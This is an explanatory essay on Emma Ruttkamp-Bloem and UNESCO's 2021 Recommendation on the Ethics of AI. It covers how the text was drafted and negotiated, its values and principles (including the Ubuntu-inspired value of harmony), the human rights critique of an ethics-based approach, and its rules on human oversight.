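# Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem on the values and principles of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

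## What the Recommendation is and how it was drafted, 2019 to 2021

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is a non-binding international standard consisting mainly of four values, ten principles and eleven areas of government policy. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it on 23 November 2021. A group of 24 independent specialists, the Ad Hoc Expert Group, wrote the first draft in 2020, and governments negotiated the final wording in 2021. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher of science and technology, chaired the expert group and has explained and defended the Recommendation ever since.

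### Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem

Ruttkamp-Bloem came to AI policy from the philosophy of science. Her 2002 book, *A Model-Theoretic Realist Interpretation of Science*, uses mathematical models to explain how scientific theories relate to reality. In her inaugural address as a professor, *Genaturaliseerde realisme* ("Naturalised realism"), she defended a realism that treats scientific knowledge as fallible and self-correcting. On this view, science keeps adjusting, in something like a spiral, rather than moving steadily towards the truth. Her later account of AI ethics as a "dynamic reasoning system" also emphasises revision.

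In 2020 she joined the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST). It is an independent body of 18 experts who advise UNESCO, scientists, decision-makers and the public, according to the University of Pretoria's *UP Philosophy professor joins prestigious UNESCO ethics commission* (2020). A biography from IUSS Pavia (2022), an Italian university institute, lists her as COMEST's rapporteur, the officer who reports on its work, in November 2022. By 2025 she was its chair, according to AIES's *Keynote Speakers* (2025), the speaker list of a conference on AI and ethics. UNESCO's *Composition of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge* (2024) lists her as a member until 2027. In 2025 she also headed the philosophy department at the University of Pretoria and led the AI ethics group at the South African Centre for AI Research.

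Ruttkamp-Bloem served until 2024 on the UN Secretary-General's AI advisory body, which António Guterres announced on 26 October 2023. United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists her among its members. She does not sit on the newer Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its South African member is Vukosi Marivate, a data scientist at her university, according to United Nations' *Panel Members*.

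After her election as chair of the expert group in 2020, Ruttkamp-Bloem gave an interview for the Engineering News article *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*. She attributed the lack of a global instrument partly to AI's disruptive nature and partly to differences in countries' readiness for it. She wanted humans to remain at the centre of their dealings with the technology, and added, "The challenge is to become the best humans we can be very fast." She thought her main task as chair was to get every member's contribution into the text.

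### Legal status

A UNESCO recommendation is soft law, meaning that states agree to the standard without taking on a legal duty to follow it. The General Conference, the assembly of UNESCO's member states, adopts the text, and governments do not ratify it as they would a treaty. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends that member states apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis" by taking appropriate steps, including legislation where necessary, within their own constitutional practice and in conformity with international law. Failing to apply the Recommendation is not itself a treaty breach, but governments are still bound by their existing duties under human rights treaties.

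States make the laws that govern AI, and they also build, buy and use AI systems themselves. UNESCO asks them to involve companies, universities and civil society, and offers these groups ethical guidance directly.

Russia proposed the words "on a voluntary basis". UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the official account of the negotiations, records that several other states thought the phrase superfluous but accepted it. The phrase then helped those who wanted firm language elsewhere. When delegates discussed the role of business enterprises, they agreed not to weaken the passage much because the whole instrument was voluntary. When Russia and Iran wanted a reference to domestic legislation in the paragraph on open data, a large majority replied that the Recommendation was not binding and so did not threaten national law. The lack of legal force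 therefore made some of the text's ambition possible, but it also means that firm wording in the Recommendation is weak evidence of what a government was prepared to do.

### Values, principles and policy areas

UNESCO arranges the substance in three layers:

- The four values are human dignity and human rights, including fundamental freedoms; a flourishing environment and flourishing ecosystems; diversity and inclusiveness; and living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies.
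- The ten principles are proportionality and do no harm; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; right to privacy, and data protection; human oversight and determination; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; awareness and literacy; and multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration.
- The eleven policy areas are ethical impact assessment; ethical governance and stewardship; data policy; development and international cooperation; environment and ecosystems; gender; culture; education and research; communication and information; economy and labour; and health and social well-being.

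The values are "motivating ideals" for policy and law. The principles make them concrete enough for policymakers to work with, and the policy areas turn both into actions for governments. For the environment, the value is that ecosystems should flourish. The principle of sustainability adds that somebody should continuously assess the human, social, cultural, economic and environmental effects of AI. Under the policy area, member states and businesses should do this assessment, which includes looking at carbon footprint, energy consumption and the extraction of raw materials. Governments should also make sure that everyone involved complies with environmental law.

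The layers do not match up one to one. Gender and culture each have a policy area but no principle of their own, and UNESCO does not assign particular principles to particular values. Trustworthiness, which is common in other AI guidelines, is on none of the three lists; the drafters treat it as the result of putting the principles into practice. They also expect values and principles to conflict at times, and they prescribe assessing each conflict in its context. That assessment must respect proportionality and human rights.

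Two definitions set the Recommendation's scope. The "life cycle" of an AI system runs from research, design and development through deployment and use to disassembly and termination, and it includes trade, financing, maintenance and monitoring. An "AI actor" is any person or organisation involved in at least one of these stages. A programmer, the company that employs her, the investor who finances the system and the person who uses it are all AI actors, and all should respect the values and principles. Responsibility could easily become diffuse among so many actors, so the text ties each actor's responsibility and liability to its role in the life cycle.

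UNESCO's drafters described AI systems loosely, as systems that can process data and information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour. They did not try to settle what AI is, because a fixed definition would have to change with the technology.

### From mandate to adoption

The project grew out of work COMEST did before Ruttkamp-Bloem was a member. The commission completed a preliminary study of AI ethics in February 2019. According to UNESCO's *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, the commission pointed out in the study that no global instrument covered all the fields that guide the development and use of AI. In November 2019 UNESCO's General Conference instructed the Director-General to prepare such an instrument, in the form of a recommendation, for its next session two years later.

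The Director-General appointed the 24 experts, who came from all of UNESCO's regions, in March 2020. They elected Ruttkamp-Bloem chair and Sang Wook Yi rapporteur, with Constanza Gomez Mont, Irena Nesterova, Golestan (Sally) Radwan and Peter-Paul Verbeek as vice-chairs. Because of the pandemic, the group met only online. It worked for six weeks in smaller groups under six coordinators, including Ruttkamp-Bloem. More than 40 observers from governments and international bodies followed its discussions in April and sent written comments. In those six weeks the group produced UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), dated 15 May.

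A public consultation followed from June to August. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports more than 800 online responses, more than 500 participants in regional meetings and about 500 in workshops open to citizens. That is a modest number of people for a text addressed to the whole world, but together they produced over 50,000 comments. The committee of 24 experts began its review in mid-August and met to revise the text from 31 August to 4 September, so it can hardly have weighed the comments one by one. The experts finished the first draft on 7 September 2020, and it went to governments that month.

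Forty-eight member states and two observers sent written comments. UNESCO's Secretariat, its permanent staff, spent January and February 2021 working these into the text. Government experts then negotiated online in two sessions, from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June 2021, chaired by Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait. Around 300 people from 102 member states and 49 observers took part across the two sessions. The United States, which did not belong to UNESCO at the time, and the Holy See attended as non-member observers.

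The April session covered only a very small part of the text. Most of the bargaining took place between the sessions, in June, when 130 experts from 70 countries spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. These consultations had no decision-making power, but the second session approved most of their proposals paragraph by paragraph. The General Conference adopted the Recommendation that November. The adopted text gives the date as the 23rd, but UNESCO's account of the process gives the 24th.

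### What the experts wrote and what governments changed

Ruttkamp-Bloem and 23 colleagues are responsible for the draft of September 2020. Governments produced the adopted wording, which she defends although she did not have the final say on it. The Secretariat revised the draft before negotiations opened, so a difference between the September draft and the adopted text may come from a written comment or from an argument in the meeting. For some passages, the rapporteur's report shows which.

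The overall design predates the negotiations. The draft that governments received in April 2021 already had four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. The experts had revised the values while drafting. In May 2020, the list of values had separate entries for dignity and human rights, included trustworthiness, and had "living in harmony" where the adopted text has peaceful, just and interconnected societies.

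Delegates also kept much of the detail. They kept the provision that AI systems should not have legal personality, though Japan wanted to leave the question open for the future. They kept the protection of whistle-blowers despite concerns from Russia and Iran, and refused the two states' request to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights. Privacy remained a right, but UNESCO records that delegates stopped calling access to information one, because some states wanted to keep to the list in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

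The adopted Recommendation differs from the experts' draft for UNESCO in other ways, several of which make it less pointed about money and power. The draft's preamble called for global cooperation so that AI strategies would not follow "only" national and commercial interests and economic competition. The adopted preamble asks instead that ethical principles guide national AI strategies. The draft named large technology companies separately in its list of AI actors, where the final list has "business enterprises". The list of ethical issues lost "weaponization" and gained "dual use" (technology with both civilian and military applications). Not all the changes had this effect. The description of AI ethics gained the word "multicultural", and the preamble now notes the UN Declaration on the Right to Development, after pressure from Iran and other states.

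The negotiation that most closely concerned Ruttkamp-Bloem's own position was about ethics and law. The experts had written that ethical values and principles can "powerfully shape" policy and legal norms, especially where the law is unclear or does not yet exist. Some governments feared that readers would conclude that human rights were no longer adequate and that ethics should replace them. Ruttkamp-Bloem explained the paragraph to the delegates, assuring them that nobody intended to replace law and arguing that ethical reflection can help people understand the issues. The delegates still insisted on a clear hierarchy, with human rights law as the most important source and ethics as guidance while the technology changes quickly.

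In the adopted paragraph, therefore, ethical values and principles "can help develop and implement" policy and law. Two other passages changed in the same direction. The September draft listed ethics first among the foundations of a normative framework for AI, while the adopted text lists it after international and national law and human rights. The experts had also declined, in their opening paragraph, to equate ethics with law, with human rights or with "a normative add-on to technologies". The adopted text drops that clause but keeps the next one, which describes ethics as a "dynamic basis" for evaluating and guiding AI.

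## Why she put values before legal norms, 2020 to 2026

Ruttkamp-Bloem agreed with the delegates that AI legislation must comply with human rights and international law, but she differed from some of them about where guidance on a new technology should start. She welcomed the choice of values as the Recommendation's foundation in the Rathenau Instituut's 2021 interview *Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept*, before governments had adopted the text. Values are not legal norms, she said, "but they are supposed to guide the shaping of legal norms". She believed that ethics could respond to AI sooner than law. She also thought that a text built on values could include ideas from Africa, Asia and Latin America that earlier guidelines, written in the Global North, had missed.

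### Ethics as an early warning

The argument about speed depends on a broad idea of ethics. Ruttkamp-Bloem separates moral problems, which concern what is right to do, from ethical problems, which concern how best to look for an answer. Ethics in this sense is a way of reasoning, and people's culture and circumstances influence which ethical system they choose to reason within. She calls AI ethics "dynamic" because the reasoning has to continue as the technology changes. Lawmakers need time to agree on a rule, but anyone who notices a new harm can point it out at once and show where the law does not yet protect people. She does not claim to have settled the older philosophical question of whether ethics or law has priority.

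The expert group was blunter in the drafts UNESCO published in 2020, whose preambles listed "the lack of agility of the law" among the difficulties AI raises. The adopted preamble mentions only the fast pace of technological development.

Her examples support the argument unevenly. She told the Rathenau Instituut about people in West Africa who label traffic data for self-driving car companies, in sweatshop conditions and for almost no pay. This is a serious wrong, but international law already recognises a right to just conditions of work, so these workers lack enforcement. She also complained that large Western companies collect data from Africans, who do not own it and have no say in the standards for the technology they help to build. That complaint is harder to fit into existing law. Her third example was a medical app in Tanzania that was worthless at first because all its data came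 from the Global North, and that took almost two years to become useful. An ethicist could have raised that problem before anyone had broken a law.

In September 2020 the experts wrote that people have a "right to be aware" when an algorithm is behind a decision. During the negotiations, delegates removed the word "right" here, as they did for access to information, according to UNESCO's rapporteur. Under the adopted text, people "should be fully informed" instead. The protection therefore survived as ethical guidance when governments were not ready to recognise it in law, but people who are not informed have no legal claim under the Recommendation.

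### "Living in harmony"

Ruttkamp-Bloem's main example of what values can bring in is "living in harmony", which UNESCO's staff had not planned. In *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), a working document for the experts' first discussions that April, the staff proposed three foundational values: human rights, leaving no one behind, and protection of the environment. The experts added "living in harmony" within weeks.

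The new value combined ideas from several regions. Ubuntu came from Africa. Ruttkamp-Bloem explained it to the Rathenau Instituut as "I am because we are", meaning that if I deny another human being's dignity, I deny my own. The idea of harmonious coexistence with nature came from Latin America and Asia. Elsewhere she has also named Buddhism and Taoism as sources. The experts wanted to show through the wording that the Recommendation was global.

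The wording changed twice, first when the experts revised their own draft and then before adoption:

| | May 2020 | September 2020 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the value | Living in harmony | Living in harmony and peace | Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
| The "greater whole" to which every human belongs | "is diminished when others are diminished in any way" | "is diminished when others are diminished in any way" | "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive" |
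| The future that AI actors should help to bring about | A future for the "common good" | An interconnected future for the benefit of all | An interconnected future for the benefit of all, consistent with human rights |
| How people should relate to each other | Without conflict and violence | "tending towards consensus with others" | "tending towards care for others" |
| What AI must not undermine | Safety | Safety | Safety, freedom and autonomous decision-making |

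Ruttkamp-Bloem regards the final wording as a solid compromise but regrets that a fair amount of cultural content disappeared. The changes to the sentence about the greater whole support her view. In the experts' version, harm to one person diminishes everyone, which is close to her explanation of Ubuntu. The adopted version describes a whole that does well when its parts do well, an idea that someone who thinks of society as a collection of separate individuals could easily accept. The adopted value also omits the words "harmony" and "harmonious" and a closing reference to the effect on "humankind as a collective".

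The experts themselves, rather than governments, dropped "common good" between May and September 2020. The adopted text still has the September draft's distinctive phrase "organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity", and UNESCO still connects the value to all living creatures and the natural environment.

During the negotiations, the United Kingdom asked what the paragraph on the greater whole was based on. The rapporteur's report names Ubuntu as the basis and cites three African philosophers. One of them, Mogobe Ramose, holds that neither the individual nor the community can pursue its purposes without recognising that they complement each other. UNESCO recorded this explanation only in the report, and none of the three versions of the value mentions Ubuntu.

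The September draft called for privacy protection "both at the personal and collective level" and for monitoring of "any homogenizing tendency", but neither phrase is in the corresponding passages of the adopted text. UNESCO did add respect for Indigenous Peoples' self-governance of their data.

### Rights, duties and the common good

Ruttkamp-Bloem thinks neither solidarity nor respect for human rights fully expresses what harmony means. Her reasons come from African debates about what a person is. On a common Western view, individuals hold rights simply because they are human, and communities come second. Many African philosophers start with the community instead, but they disagree about what follows for rights. At one extreme, Claude Ake finds only communal duties in African political thought, and no individual rights. Others, such as Kwasi Wiredu and Thaddeus Metz, accept individual rights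 to varying degrees.

She relies most on the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye, whose moderate position gives the individual and the community equal moral standing. He holds that people are social by nature, and that no one is a complete individual before belonging to a community. The common good therefore consists of goods that everyone needs, such as peace, dignity and respect, and is more than the sum of what individuals happen to want. Gyekye accepts that individuals have rights, which help them develop themselves. But he considers duties to others equally important, and he denies that anyone may exercise a right in a way that damages values such as harmony and solidarity. By duty, or "responsibility", he means a caring attitude towards other people's well-being. On his account, the change from "consensus" to "care for others" may have brought the Recommendation closer to African ethics.

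Motsamai Molefe goes further, arguing that people attain personhood by developing virtues that serve others, and that the duties involved take priority even over rights. He contrasts this with the view that human rights exist mainly to protect a person's ability to choose and pursue her own goals. For Molefe, a society owes its members the basic goods they need for a life of dignity, because without these they cannot fully become persons.

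Ruttkamp-Bloem asks drafters to notice that a list of individual entitlements may seem foreign to people who think first of what they owe each other. She does not conclude that Africans reject human rights or should reject them. She admits that speaking of Africa as a single whole is risky, and that Western communitarians such as Charles Taylor have also criticised individualistic accounts of rights. Her own position resembles Molefe's in one respect. In *Reflections on AI*, a 2024 interview with TUM IEAI, an AI ethics institute in Munich, she described AI ethics in terms of ethical entitlements that place positive duties on governments and everyone else involved with AI. She said they must ensure that the technology does not threaten people's ability to attain a life of well-being.

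### Epistemic justice and the charge of relativism

Ruttkamp-Bloem also has a moral reason for wanting more traditions in the text. She sees Africa's exclusion from supposedly global debates on AI as an epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for a wrong that people suffer as knowers. One kind, testimonial injustice, occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility, as when people at a conference ignore an African researcher's findings because she is African. Another kind, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when a group lacks the concepts to understand and describe its own experience because others have kept it from helping to form them. A community that thinks of data as belonging to families might suffer this injustice if international guidelines refer only to individuals.

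She suspects that such exclusion and biased AI reinforce each other. Developers who do not take Africans seriously as contributors are more likely to build systems that represent Africans badly, and these systems strengthen the prejudice. She suggests a similar loop between the lack of shared concepts and systems that deny people opportunities or resources. She presents both loops as probable and has not tested either.

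Her remedy is to let communities that share a value interpret it in their own terms. Her example for TUM IEAI was privacy, which people in collectivist and individualist traditions both take seriously but will interpret differently. One application of Ubuntu, described in the University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), suggests what this could mean in practice. It treats data as a shared resource that people govern through cooperation and care, and so rethinks consent, privacy and ownership in terms of relationships. Ruttkamp-Bloem expects people to follow guidance more readily when they recognise its language as their own. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim and she offers no evidence for it.

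Dorine van Norren, who coordinated UNESCO affairs in the Netherlands from 2016 to 2020, makes a related case in *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* (2023), a critical review of the COMEST study that preceded the Recommendation. She argues that different value systems may lead people to program and apply AI differently, and that a people's language carries its worldview. She treats Ubuntu as one worldview among several and wants these worldviews to enrich the human rights debate. In an earlier working paper, *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu* (2020), she observed that Africa had so far played little part in designing AI algorithms.

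Ruttkamp-Bloem argues that cultures can interpret the values for themselves without making them mean whatever they want, because every interpretation has to stay within international law and people must make clear what meaning they give to a value. The Recommendation already has one such provision, which leaves individuals and groups free to define "quality of life" as long as their definition does not violate human rights or dignity.

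This answers the charge of relativism, but it leaves less room for the African theories than some of their defenders would want. If duties take priority over rights, as Molefe believes, a community might restrict a member's privacy for the sake of its shared life. The Recommendation requires any limit on human rights to have a lawful basis and to be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Communal duties can therefore influence how people explain a right and what they ask for beyond it, but cannot override it. The conflict is less sharp than the contrast between African and Western ethics suggests, because human rights law also recognises duties to the community, in Article 29 of the Universal Declaration and in a chapter of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights.

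A harder problem is deciding who may speak for a culture. Governments negotiate international texts, and a government can present its own preferences as its people's tradition. The Recommendation asks states to take account of people's customs and religion, but it gives human rights precedence over both. Russia wanted to delete both the mention of customs and the precedence of human rights. According to UNESCO, the other delegates kept both provisions as a delicate compromise. Ruttkamp-Bloem wants negotiators to engage with the communities themselves. She has suggested that technology ambassadors, the diplomats some states send to deal with large technology companies, could act as cultural interpreters in negotiations. But ambassadors also work for governments, so this would not solve the problem.

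People within a tradition disagree about it too. The University of Cape Town discusses work by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who examine Ubuntu from an African feminist perspective and warn that patriarchal interpretations may reproduce marginalisation. Expecting everyone to tend towards consensus could put pressure on women or dissenters to give way. The adopted text refers to freedom and autonomous decision-making, so it protects them better than the wording Ruttkamp-Bloem regrets losing.

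### The human rights objection

Global Partners Digital (GPD), an organisation that works on human rights in digital policy, was disappointed that UNESCO had chosen an "ethical" approach over one based on human rights. In *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (30 April 2021), GPD accepted that ethical approaches are not problematic in themselves. It was disappointed because it expected the Recommendation to matter even without legal force, since many states would look to soft law in the absence of a global treaty.

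GPD argued that human rights law already covers most of the harms at issue, such as discrimination and intrusions on privacy. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights clarify what states and companies should do when business activities affect these rights. States interpret human rights law differently, but a new ethical framework could not easily gain the same recognition. Developing a separate framework suggests the existing one is inadequate and gives states a chance to agree on weaker standards. GPD wrote that some advocates of ethics act in good faith, but others see a way to avoid their obligations or to discredit human rights law altogether.

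GPD also complained that the draft did not define "ethics", "quality of life" or "just" societies, and wanted this language removed because governments could interpret it to suit themselves. It considered the draft's requirement of a final human decision in matters of life and death far too narrow. A judge's sentence, for example, can seriously affect a person's rights without being such a matter.

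GPD was more satisfied with the outcome of the negotiations. Its second assessment, also titled *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI*, found that the final text mostly treated ethics as a supplement to human rights, not a replacement. It also welcomed the provision against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but still objected to the undefined terms, including "just" societies. Renaming the harmony value therefore removed some cultural content without meeting GPD's demand for precise language. GPD also worried that ethical impact assessments might distract governments from assessments based purely on human rights.

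The final text had moved further towards GPD's position than GPD acknowledged in its second assessment. UNESCO extended the requirement for a final human decision to cases where the effects are irreversible or difficult to reverse. Under the text, people should also be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and make submissions to a staff member who can correct it. Public authorities should assess their own AI systems and prohibit any use that would violate human rights obligations. GPD had asked for human oversight wherever an AI decision may have legal effects, but governments did not go that far.

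In the 2024 interview with TUM IEAI, Ruttkamp-Bloem acknowledged that AI ethics is soft law and that in some cases it cannot do for governance what human rights law can. She cited the interim report of the UN advisory body on which she then sat, which treated international law as the bottom line for governing AI. But she denied that ethics threatens human rights. She called ethics a tool and the "first kind of flag" for violations, because it involves continually reflecting on where norms and values come from.

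In this division of labour, ethics identifies harms and law provides the minimum protection. This answers the fear, shared by the delegates in 2021, that ethics will replace human rights, but it does not answer GPD's worry about evasion. A company can publish ethical principles to show good intentions while it resists legal duties, and identifying harms will not stop it. However, GPD named no government or company that had used ethics in this way. Ruttkamp-Bloem's case for putting values first is strongest for harms that the law has not yet addressed. Where a right already exists, as with discrimination, a court is more useful to victims than another warning.

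Human rights bodies have meanwhile become more specific about AI. On 18 June 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights published a report on states' obligations throughout the life cycle of AI systems, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. On 6 October the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany calls it the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI's effects on human rights. The Council reaffirmed that international law applies to the design, development and use of AI, and called on states to address its negative effects on human rights. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

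The timing gives Ruttkamp-Bloem's argument about speed some support, since the resolution came almost five years after UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation. But the Council had been adopting resolutions on new digital technologies since 2019, and these, like UNESCO's recommendations, do not bind states. In the preamble of Resolution 63/15, the Council refers to UNESCO's work alongside human rights treaties and mentions the risks of AI for cultural diversity and for languages with few digital resources.

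## How she explains the values and principles, 2021 to 2024

In March 2023 Ruttkamp-Bloem explained the Recommendation to a workshop on machine learning in citizen science at the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste. Her slides, *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2023), mostly quote the adopted text, but she arranged it differently and added a few remarks in brackets. She gave more of her own views in interviews in 2021 and 2024, especially on trust and on why AI needs ethics.

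### The six aims in the Trieste lecture

In the lecture, Ruttkamp-Bloem grouped the values, principles and policy areas under six aims:

| Aim | Values | Principles | Policy areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting human rights and dignity | Human rights and dignity; diversity and inclusiveness; peaceful, just and interconnected societies | All | All |
| Preventing harm, safety and security risks, and problematic effects on society | None listed | Proportionality and do no harm; safety and security; privacy and data protection; awareness and literacy; transparency and explainability | Data policy; culture; communication and information; health and social well-being |
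| Ensuring diversity and inclusiveness, including gender equality | Human rights and dignity; peaceful, just and interconnected societies | Fairness and non-discrimination | Gender; economy and labour |
| Achieving accountability and human oversight | None listed | Human oversight and determination; responsibility and accountability | Ethical impact assessment; ethical governance and stewardship |
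| Contributing to sustainability and environmental protection | Environment and ecosystem flourishing | Sustainability | Environment and ecosystems; education and research |
| Realising inclusive, multi-stakeholder approaches | None listed | Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration; awareness and literacy | Development and international cooperation |

Below the first row, every policy area appears once, and only one principle, awareness and literacy, appears twice. Ruttkamp-Bloem wrote beside it that civil society is "the most powerful weapon against possible harmful AI systems".

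Some of the pairings are debatable. The slides give no reason for placing education and research under sustainability. They place transparency under the prevention of harm, whereas UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), a questionnaire for officials who buy AI systems, groups it with accountability. The Recommendation supports both choices, because transparency helps people detect harm and liability rules cannot work without it.

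It is unclear whether Ruttkamp-Bloem devised the six aims herself. They are not headings in the Recommendation, and UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) uses five other categories, including legal and economic ones. But several of her slide titles, including "Downsides of self-regulation", also appear in a presentation that Squicciarini (2022) gave for UNESCO about nine months earlier. Ruttkamp-Bloem probably worked from shared UNESCO material, and the aims may come from there too.

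### Human rights and dignity

The first row of the table reflects her comment that human rights and dignity concern "basically, all other principles and all policy areas". The Recommendation supports this view. UNESCO defines dignity in terms of each individual's intrinsic and equal worth, and treats it as the foundation of human rights. Under the Recommendation, no person or community should suffer physical, economic, social, political, cultural or mental harm or subordination at any stage of an AI system's life cycle. Nobody may treat children, older people or the ill as objects when AI helps to care for them. New technologies should also give people new ways to defend and exercise their rights.

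A value that applies to everything gives little guidance on any one question. Its main practical use is to limit what people may do in the name of the other values and principles.

Ruttkamp-Bloem told her audience that AI can harm individuals so deep in their lives that it will ultimately harm humanity as a whole. She cited the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who held that modern risks differ from earlier ones because they cross all borders and affect even future generations. She concluded from the adopted sentence about the "greater whole" that every human should be allowed to thrive, so on her reading the value that began with Ubuntu also supports each individual's claim to thrive.

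She listed human rights violations and, in brackets, "ethics blue-washing" (using ethical language to cover up bad conduct) among the downsides of self-regulation. So she shares GPD's worry about evasion, but she blames self-regulation, whereas GPD blamed the ethical approach.

### Environmental flourishing and sustainability

Under the environmental value, AI actors should reduce the carbon footprint of their systems and avoid using natural resources unsustainably. UNESCO's (2023) booklet of key facts about the Recommendation cites a 2019 finding that training one AI model can emit more than 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, about five times the lifetime emissions of an average car. The figure is too old to be of much use in judging the models of 2026. The Recommendation sets no limit on emissions, so a company could claim to comply by making each use of its system more efficient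 while its total consumption grows.

UNESCO says ecosystems should be protected because humans and other living beings need them to enjoy the benefits of AI. This is an odd reason, since it makes nature a means to technology. The value of interconnected societies is closer to the Latin American and Asian ideas that Ruttkamp-Bloem wanted to include, because it connects all living creatures with each other.

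The principle of sustainability covers more than the environment. Its aims will keep changing, and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals are the current version. AI may help or hinder these aims, depending on how countries at different levels of development apply it. In the lecture she quoted a passage recommending incentives to use AI to prepare for disasters and monitor ecosystems.

She also cites future generations as a reason to include every region in the discussion. She told TUM IEAI that Africa has the lowest median age in the world, and that people are now deciding how to regulate a world that future generations will have to live in.

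### Diversity, inclusion and fairness

The value of diversity and inclusiveness protects both participation and the choice not to use AI. Under this value, nobody should restrict people's lifestyle choices, beliefs or opinions, and UNESCO counts "the optional use of AI systems" among these choices. Governments and companies should also help countries that lack infrastructure, skills or laws, and should never exploit those gaps. This provision addresses what Ruttkamp-Bloem calls "ethics dumping", which means moving work that would be unacceptable at home to places with weaker protection.

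Under the principle of fairness, AI actors should make "all reasonable efforts" to avoid discriminatory results, and victims of discrimination should have an effective remedy. The principle also calls for everyone to have access to the benefits of AI, including people in rural areas and speakers of different languages. The most technologically advanced countries have a "responsibility of solidarity" towards the least advanced. An accurate medical system that works only in English could therefore meet the requirements on discrimination in London but fail to give people in rural Tanzania access to its benefits.

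UNESCO gives the example of AI that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. In one study, it was right for 73% of people with lighter skin and 60.5% of people with darker skin. The Recommendation would require the developer to try to close this gap, but it does not specify how small the gap must be or whether equal accuracy is the right measure of fairness. Developers and regulators have to settle both questions for each system.

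In her lecture, she connects fairness with gender and work. Governments should use AI to reduce the gaps between men and women, or at least make sure it does not widen them. She ended by calling for open action against "data colonialism", by which critics mean taking data from people who have little say in its use and receive little benefit. The term does not appear in the Recommendation's values or principles. She uses it to give a sharper description of the unfairness she sees.

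### Proportionality and do no harm

Proportionality comes first among the ten principles, and it places the burden of justification on whoever wants to use AI. UNESCO begins by observing that AI does not necessarily help humans or ecosystems to flourish. People must justify both the choice to use AI and the choice of a particular method, and the method has to meet three conditions:

- It should be appropriate and proportional to a legitimate aim.
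- It should not infringe the Recommendation's four values and, in particular, must not violate or abuse human rights.
- It should suit the context and rest on rigorous scientific foundations.

Each condition can rule out a system that meets the other two. Software meant to detect dishonest job applicants from their faces might serve a legitimate aim, but it would fail the third condition if no sound research supported the method. A system that accurately identifies participants in a peaceful protest would fail the second condition.

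Anyone who expects harm should assess the risk and act to prevent the harm. UNESCO also says nobody should use AI for social scoring (rating people on their general behaviour) or mass surveillance, and calls this the first such provision in an international instrument of its kind. The provision does not define either practice.

In the lecture, Ruttkamp-Bloem placed safety and security next to proportionality. Safety concerns unwanted harm, and security concerns vulnerability to attack. She added that the principle "is also about accuracy and robustness", which the adopted paragraph does not mention.

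### Human oversight and determination

Governments should ensure that people can always trace ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system to a human being or an existing legal entity, such as a company. UNESCO accepts that people will sometimes rely on AI because it works well. But only humans may decide to cede control, they may do so only "in limited contexts", and they remain responsible afterwards. Oversight includes "inclusive public oversight" as well as supervision by an individual, so a city may need to do more than assign an employee to monitor the system.

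The Recommendation contains two rules on life and death decisions. Under the oversight principle, people should not cede such decisions to AI "as a rule", which leaves room for exceptions. Under proportionality, a human should make the final determination, and the drafters mention no exceptions. In her slides, Ruttkamp-Bloem quotes only the first rule. The difference between the rules would matter for an AI-controlled heart implant that must deliver a shock within seconds. The first rule could permit the implant, while the second would seem to forbid it unless the doctor's decision to fit it counts as the final determination.

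AI agents raise a similar question about ordinary work. An agent carries out a task in many steps, choosing most of them itself, and by 2026 people use both single agents and large teams of them. Under the principle, responsibility still clearly stays with the people and companies who build, sell and use the agent, but the principle is much less clear about control. Someone who approves a task has not approved each step, and may not understand the steps well enough to judge them. If an agent might delete records that nobody can restore, the rule on irreversible effects requires a human decision first, so the developer has to predict which steps are irreversible and make the agent stop there. UNESCO's examples of serious decisions are prison sentences and medical treatments, which a person can review one at a time.

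Ruttkamp-Bloem told TUM IEAI in 2024 that the biggest misconception about AI was that it had reached human level or was very close to it. Her view is out of date. By December 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People still disagree about what "human level" means, but it is no longer an obvious mistake to think AI is close to it.

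Her reason for concern has held up better than the remark itself. She thought the misconception pressured companies and universities to adopt AI, and she gave the example of people who expect generative AI to transform African education for the better. She replied that many rural children would have no access to it, and that others would have no teacher to help them with unreliable answers. Better models can reduce the errors, but they do not provide villages with electricity or teachers.

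### Trustworthiness as respect for users

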